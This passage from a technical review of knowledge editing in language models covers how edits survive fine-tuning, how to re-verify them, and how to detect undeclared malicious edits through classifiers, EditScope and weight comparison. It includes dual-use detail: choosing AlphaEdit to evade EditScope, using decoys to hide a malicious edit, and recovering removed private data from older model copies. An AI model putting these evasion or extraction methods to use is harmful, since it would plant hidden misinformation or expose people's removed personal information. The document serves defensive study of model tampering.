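| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

Yang and colleagues' own method, LocFT-BF, is ordinary fine-tuning confined to a small part of the model, such as one MLP matrix in layer 22 of Llama 3. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed fine-tuning as a way to edit. Yang and colleagues argue that those researchers had used it badly, by training on each fact until the model memorised it before moving to the next. LocFT-BF instead goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly in small batches.

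The comparison is somewhat biased towards LocFT-BF, because it trains on all 3,000 edits together, while its competitors have to preserve earlier edits as new ones arrive. Yang and colleagues also chose which layer to train using zsRE edits and three of the five ability tests. Even so, the gaps in edit success are very large, and training on all the edits together is an advantage for re-editing, because an operator with a good record of past edits can train on them all again. At 0.27 seconds per edit, repeating all 3,000 in Llama 3 would take about 14 minutes.

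LocFT-BF is less reliable when questions are reworded. Success was then between 50% and 76% on zsRE, and only 12% on CounterFact in Qwen2.5. The method does scale, though. When Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, edit success was 99.8% and general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. That model is far larger than any in the studies of edit decay, but their main experiments didn't fine-tune it on another task afterwards. LocFT-BF is a promising way to put edits back, but there is no evidence yet that its edits last longer.

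Other recent methods also cope with long sequences:

- ENCORE, from Gupta and colleagues, stops training on each fact early and limits the growth of the matrix. They used it to make 10,000 edits in sequence without loss of performance on other tasks.
- *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 92% edit success after 7,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 2% for AlphaEdit.
- *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts, and gives examples of early edits that still worked after 20,000.
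- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that with lifelong normalization, which rescales new edits using statistics from earlier ones, a history of edits can make later ones work better.

Editing therefore doesn't have to cause the damage seen in Li and colleagues' tests. But these methods made their edits back to back, whereas re-editing comes after a fine-tuning run. Statistics or settings from the earlier edits could fit the fine-tuned model poorly.

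### Fine-tuning first, editing last

The simplest alternative to re-editing is to make all edits after fine-tuning. The edits then aren't exposed to training that might erase them, and the editing method uses the keys of the final model.

Editing after fine-tuning instead of before may also help the fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues found that models they had edited first did worse on the fine-tuning tasks, by an average of about 15% for full fine-tuning, 6% for LoRA and 7% for DoRA. The effect varied widely between models. With full fine-tuning, the loss was 37% in Llama 2, where full fine-tuning went badly even without editing, and 7% in GPT-J, while GPT-2 XL did very slightly better. I expect some loss from editing first, but I can't tell from these results how much.

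Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied order more systematically, with a different second step. They combined editing with compression, which makes a model smaller by removing weights or storing them less precisely. Their measure of order sensitivity is the difference between the scores from the two possible orders. Applied to fine-tuning, it would be

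|edit success (edit, then fine-tune) − edit success (fine-tune, then edit)|

Cheng and colleagues measured the first of these scores many times, but not the second.

The order of editing and compression often mattered a great deal. Removing weights after editing usually left fewer working edits than removing weights first. Storing weights less precisely gave mixed results. Compressing first worked better with a method called AWQ, while editing first worked better with GPTQ. These results support testing both orders more than they support always editing last.

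Editing after fine-tuning doesn't suit a publisher who corrects a base model for thousands of unknown users to fine-tune. It also doesn't settle what a company should do if it fine-tunes the same model every few months. That company could do all its training on an unedited branch and apply every recorded edit to a copy before each release, so that old edits never accumulate. It would then have to repeat every edit instead of only the failed ones. With MEMIT, repeating 1,000 edits would take nearly five hours, compared with about one hour for 200 failures. The company would also have to keep the unedited branch away from users, because it would lack any safety or privacy edits.

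### Protecting edits during training

An operator who can't edit the model after fine-tuning might add the edited facts to the fine-tuning data, which would train the model to keep them. Five wordings of each of 1,000 facts would make 5,000 examples, a small addition to the 170,000 that Cheng and colleagues used.

LocFT-BF can store thousands of facts through training, but it trains only on those facts and updates only one carefully chosen part of the model. Yang and colleagues also tried training all the parameters or several layers at once, but abandoned both options because performance was poor. Mixing edited facts into a normal fine-tuning run is still worth trying, but it is untested as a way to preserve edits.

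Cheng and colleagues suggest two ways to restrict what fine-tuning changes, and have tested neither. One is a penalty on shifts in the activations of the edited layers, which could take this form:

training loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖h_ℓ(x) now − h_ℓ(x) before fine-tuning‖²

The sum runs over the edited layers ℓ and a set of prompts x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the prompts include the edited facts, the penalty could counter both overwriting and key drift, because it holds the layers' output steady regardless of what would change it. It wouldn't prevent later layers from rerouting that output.

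The other proposal borrows AlphaEdit's projection and applies it to the fine-tuning updates, so that they can't touch the directions an edit uses. For a single key k, training would replace each update ΔW with

ΔW (I − kkᵀ / (kᵀk))

In the earlier example of overwriting, the whole LoRA update lay along the edited key, so the projection would have removed the update and preserved the edit. But in the example of key drift, the edited matrix never changed, so protecting it would have achieved nothing. Freezing the edited layers doesn't protect against key drift either.

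He and colleagues recommend LoRA when keeping edits is a priority, based on their work with image generators. The advice doesn't transfer well to language models, since GPT-J kept more of its zsRE edits after full fine-tuning than after LoRA in most of Cheng and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues also call for editing methods designed to withstand fine-tuning, which seems a better long-term aim than repairing edits after each run.

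Cheng and colleagues found that edits that survived fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations more than edits that fine-tuning erased, so stronger edits may last longer. But their comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind, and Wen and Zhang found that even edits with a probability above 99% faded. Making edits stronger could also worsen the growth that Gupta and colleagues blame for damaging models.

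### Keeping edits outside the model

Besides SERAC, several methods keep edits out of the original weights. GRACE stores them in an added module, and *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) uses separate LoRA modules. An operator can update or remove such edits without changing the rest of the model.

The main objection is that GRACE and SERAC change a model's structure in ways that popular software for running models efficiently doesn't support, as Li and colleagues point out. Running the MMLU exam on Llama 2 took them 103 minutes with vLLM, one such program, and 840 minutes without it. Storage and lookup time also grow with the number of edits.

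External edits may also fail to carry over to reworded questions. In the *MEMOIR* tests, a model given 7,000 edits with GRACE answered every original question correctly but only 31% of the reworded ones. Studies disagree about GRACE's side effects. *MEMOIR* reports that it left unrelated answers unchanged. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, 100 GRACE edits reduced Llama 2's MMLU score to zero, possibly because of a problem with the set-up.

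Fine-tuning can also affect edits that are stored externally. GRACE finds the relevant edit by comparing the model's internal vectors with stored ones, so training that shifts those vectors could prevent it from finding the edit. SERAC's separate classifier doesn't depend on those vectors, so SERAC is the safer choice for a model that will keep changing, if the operator controls the whole system and can accept slower answers.

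## Checking an edited model after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, an operator needs to know whether the model's beneficial edits still work and whether it contains undeclared malicious edits. The beneficial edits are easier to check because the operator has a list of questions and expected answers for them, but not for the malicious ones.

### Testing the edits on record

To re-verify an edited model, the operator tests it before fine-tuning, saves every answer, and repeats the same tests with the same settings afterwards. The tests use the original, reworded and neighbouring prompts on record for each edit. They also check the model's general ability and its performance on the company's own task.

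The rewordings matter because an edit can keep working on its own prompt but fail on others if the model has learned a shortcut rather than the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that current methods encourage such shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks use a meaningless pattern in the input to force a particular output.

It helps to have the model generate its answers unaided and to save the probabilities as well as the text. In Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example, "Apple" was still the top answer after losing most of its probability, so a pass-or-fail test at that point would have counted the edit as successful shortly before it failed.

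Privacy and safety edits need extra tests. A model that doesn't give out a removed address when asked in the ordinary way may still contain it. Baser and colleagues recovered many original answers with a learned prefix, so tests of a privacy edit should include attempts to extract the information, both before and after fine-tuning. Tests of a safety edit should cover harmful requests on many topics, and somebody should read a sample of the responses, because a classifier can rate repetitive nonsense as safe.

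The operator should then compare the results edit by edit. Suppose a model has 200 edits:

| | Works after fine-tuning | Fails after fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked before | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Failed before | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Edit success is 90% both before and after fine-tuning, but 15 of the 180 edits that worked before have broken, a flip ratio of 8.3%. If three of those 15 edits had removed people's addresses, the model now has a serious fault that the average doesn't show.

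A changed answer to a neighbouring question is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning might have changed it even in an unedited model. Fine-tuning an unedited copy on the same data would show whether the same answer changes. This requires a second training run, so it makes most sense when many neighbouring answers have changed.

### How many edits to test

A computer can check thousands of short answers quickly, so an operator can often test every factual edit. Sampling is more useful when people have to read the responses.

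Suppose a model has 10,000 edits, and the operator picks 300 at random and finds that they all work. If 1% of the edits had failed, the chance of seeing no failures in the sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The operator can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, if none of n random checks fails, the upper limit on that rate is roughly 3/n. If one of the 300 checks fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

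The earlier calculations of how many edits a training run erases assumed that edits survive or fail independently. This calculation doesn't need that assumption, because the randomness comes from choosing the sample. But the result applies only to this copy of the model and to the kinds of questions in the test.

A 1% failure rate would still mean 100 broken edits out of 10,000. The sample also provides very little assurance about any particular edit, which has only a 3% chance of being included, or about small groups of edits. If 500 of the edits correct drug doses, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and even if all 15 succeed, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as about 18%. An operator should therefore test every edit whose failure could do serious harm, and sample only from the rest.

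### Detecting edits nobody declared

An edit can leave signs in how a model produces an answer, even when the answer looks ordinary. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to recognise those signs. For each question, the classifier receives the model's last-layer vector at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. Its training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

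The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of edited facts that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The results varied a lot with the editing method (all figures are percentages):

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
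| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

ROME's edits are easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, and MALMEN raises its confidence in the new answer only slightly, so edited and unedited facts are harder to tell apart with either method.

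The test conditions favoured the detector. The researchers knew the editing method, included only successful edits and edited half of the test facts. When edited and unedited facts had the same answers, such as two statements ending in "Berlin", the detector's score for MEMIT edits in GPT-J on zsRE fell from 88.7% to 71.3%.

A defender also wants to know whether an edit is malicious. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish unedited facts, ordinary updates and four kinds of harmful edit: misinformation, offensive content, bias and misleading advice. The average F1 was 74.5%, and the lowest error rate was 13.82%. Unedited facts were the hardest to identify, and the classifiers tended to label them as edited.

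The editing methods in that study were GRACE and two others that don't depend on a fact having a named subject, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those for ROME and MEMIT. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on one editing method and tested them on another. In 111 of 144 comparisons, the classifier kept more than 60% of its original performance. This helps a defender who doesn't know the attacker's method somewhat, but even in those comparisons the classifier could have lost almost 40% of its performance.

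*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 84.2% for detecting modified facts using only the released model, without training a classifier.

### Why most alerts would be false

In a real model, far fewer than half of the facts are likely to be edited. Suppose a defender checks 10,000 facts, of which 10 are edited, with a detector that finds 90% of edited facts and wrongly flags 5% of unedited ones:

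true alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are correct. Yet on a test set with equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the same detector would have an F1 of about 92%, similar to the scores for ROME. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Such a detector can still narrow the search, since checking 509 flagged answers against a reliable reference is much faster than checking 10,000. The flagged answers must also be checked before selective reversal, because otherwise the method from Jiang and colleagues would try to undo hundreds of edits that never happened.

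The detector's larger weakness is that it checks only the facts the defender supplies, so it can't flag the garlic claim unless the defender thinks to include it.

### Reading the planted answer from the weights

EditScope, from the same study as bottom-rank approximation, looks for an edit without a list of questions. Youssef and colleagues make many practice edits, each planting a known answer, and insert the edited matrices into the model one at a time. With each matrix in place, they train the other weights in one layer so that the model outputs the planted answer when given five fixed, meaningless tokens. After training on 600 edited matrices, they insert a matrix with an unknown edit and read the model's output.

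The table shows how often EditScope named the right answer, first for the kinds of relation it had trained on and then for new ones:

| Editing method and model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME, Llama 3 | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
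| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope works well for ROME and MEND but almost never for AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues believe AlphaEdit's edits are less prominent in the weights. An attacker who knows about this weakness could choose AlphaEdit.

The result is also only part of the edited fact. Knowing that somebody planted "Belgium" doesn't reveal whom the edit was about, or whether it changed their citizenship, birthplace or employer. A separate classifier predicted the relation from the edited matrix. In Llama 3, it was right 79% of the time with five possible relations, but only 27% with 30. Each test matrix contained a single edit, so a model with hundreds of edits would be harder to check.

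Using EditScope requires knowing which matrix to read, and Youssef and colleagues found two signs that a matrix has been edited. First, its rows can become much more alike. In GPT-2 XL, their average similarity rose by a factor of more than 175 for one relation, but in Llama 3 there was no significant change. The second sign comes from removing between 0 and 15 of the matrix's strongest components and counting how many different continuations the model gives for the same ordinary text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, which gave 1.84 and 1.36.

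### Detectors on fine-tuned models

Nobody appears to have tested any of these detectors on a model that was fine-tuned after the edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* comes closest. It trained a classifier on edited copies of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then applied it to edited versions of instruction-tuned GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. F1 was between 91% and 95% for ROME and between 71% and 79% for MEMIT. The detector coped with a different version of each model, but the paper seems to have edited publicly available models that were already instruction-tuned, so no fine-tuning followed the edits.

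Results may well be worse when fine-tuning comes last. The classifier relies partly on the model's high confidence in edited answers, and fine-tuning can reduce that confidence long before the answer changes. Fine-tuning might also make the model more confident about unedited facts, which could cause more false alarms. EditScope assumes the weights outside the edited matrices are the originals, but full fine-tuning changes them all.

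More encouragingly, the performance of Li and colleagues' classifiers was only weakly related to how well the edits had worked, so even a failed edit may leave traces. An edit that fine-tuning has erased might leave similar traces, though this is a guess.

A company could test the detector by editing a trusted copy of its base model with harmless facts, fine-tuning that copy on the company's data, and counting how many of the surviving edits the detector finds. Running the detector on unedited facts would give the false-alarm rate.

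### Comparing the model with a trusted original

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights to check for edits. If nobody has fine-tuned the model, this is the most reliable check available. Li and colleagues call detecting edits this way trivial.

The difference can also show which subject was edited. In the first small example, subtracting the original matrix from the edited one gives the rows (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both are multiples of (1, 0, 0), the key of the edited subject.

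Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extend this to many edits. With MEMIT, the rank of the difference (its number of independent directions) generally equals the number of edits. Once corrected for the covariance matrix C that MEMIT uses, those directions span the same space as the edited keys. The researchers then compute the key of each candidate subject in the original model and check how much of it lies in that space. This method found over 99% of the edited subjects in an instruction-tuned Llama 3.

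The method needs the original weights, the editing algorithm and its settings, and a list that includes the right subjects. A defender worried about medical misinformation could start with a list of diseases and drugs.

Sun and colleagues present their method as an attack because it also works on privacy edits. Anyone with copies of the model from before and after the edit could find out whose information the publisher removed, then prompt the older copy for it. The researchers propose adding decoys to the update to hide the real subjects, but decoys could also hide a malicious edit.

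Fine-tuning makes the difference much harder to interpret. Suppose full fine-tuning adds (0.1, 0.3, −0.2) to the first row of the small edited matrix and (−0.2, −0.4, 0.5) to the second. The difference from the original becomes (−0.9, 0.3, −0.2) and (0.8, −0.4, 0.5), and the rows are no longer multiples of one key. In this example, the large first column is still a sign of the edit. In a real model, training changes millions of entries in every matrix, and whether an edit still stands out depends on how strong it is relative to those changes.

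A LoRA fine-tune is easier to check if the adapter is still separate. The base weights should then match the original exactly, and any difference is suspicious. The adapter needs its own tests because it can also contain an edit. Once a rank-8 adapter is merged, the difference in a matrix that also received a rank-one edit can have a rank of up to nine, with no indication of which part came from the edit. But if the adapter covered only attention, a change in an MLP matrix would still need explaining.

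For these reasons, it is better to check a downloaded model before fine-tuning it. The weights are easiest to compare at that stage, and the detectors have been tested on freshly edited models. The evidence for reversal also comes from models without later training. The company should keep the checked copy in case it needs to repeat the comparison.

### Signatures and declared edits

Comparing weights requires knowing that the reference copy is genuine, which a digital signature can establish. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher released that exact file. A signature doesn't show that the model is free of malicious edits, since the publisher or an employee could have made one before signing.

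In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues propose that platforms such as Hugging Face verify whether an uploaded model was produced by the training its uploader describes. This would address the case of a summarising model with a hidden edit, but it would be expensive if it required repeating the training. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare which facts they changed and which editing methods they used.

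An attacker wouldn't declare a malicious edit, so the badge can't expose one on its own. Declarations are more useful when the edited model can be compared with a trusted original. If a publisher declares 20 MEMIT edits and the difference between the two models' weights has a rank of 23, someone should ask what accounts for the other three. Declarations would also give users the test prompts they need for re-verification, except for privacy edits, where publishing the details would reveal the information the edit was meant to remove.

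A more ambitious proposal is a model that only the holder of a private key can edit without damaging its general abilities. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be hard to build.

### What EU law requires

Youssef and colleagues cite Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act as recognising the risk of malicious changes to models. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on pre-trained components.

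A malicious edit in a downloaded base model seems to fit that description, so a provider of a high-risk system has a good legal reason to look for one. But Article 15(5) doesn't specifically require a weight comparison, an edit detector or a new test after every fine-tuning run. Losing a beneficial edit fits better under Article 15's general requirement that high-risk systems remain accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. An ordinary customer-service chatbot would usually fall outside these rules.

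As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies should check the version of the Act currently in force.

### When to check again

Any change to the weights is a reason to test again, whether it comes from fine-tuning, merging an adapter, re-editing or compression. This includes repeating a training run with the same data, because a different random seed can change the outcome of a safety test.

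Some tests need repeating even when the weights stay the same. A new way of extracting hidden information is a reason to retest privacy edits. A change to the standing instructions in the prompt could affect a safety edit, especially one made with DINM, which relies partly on such an instruction. When Germany gets another chancellor, the edit naming Friedrich Merz will be out of date even though it still passes its old test.
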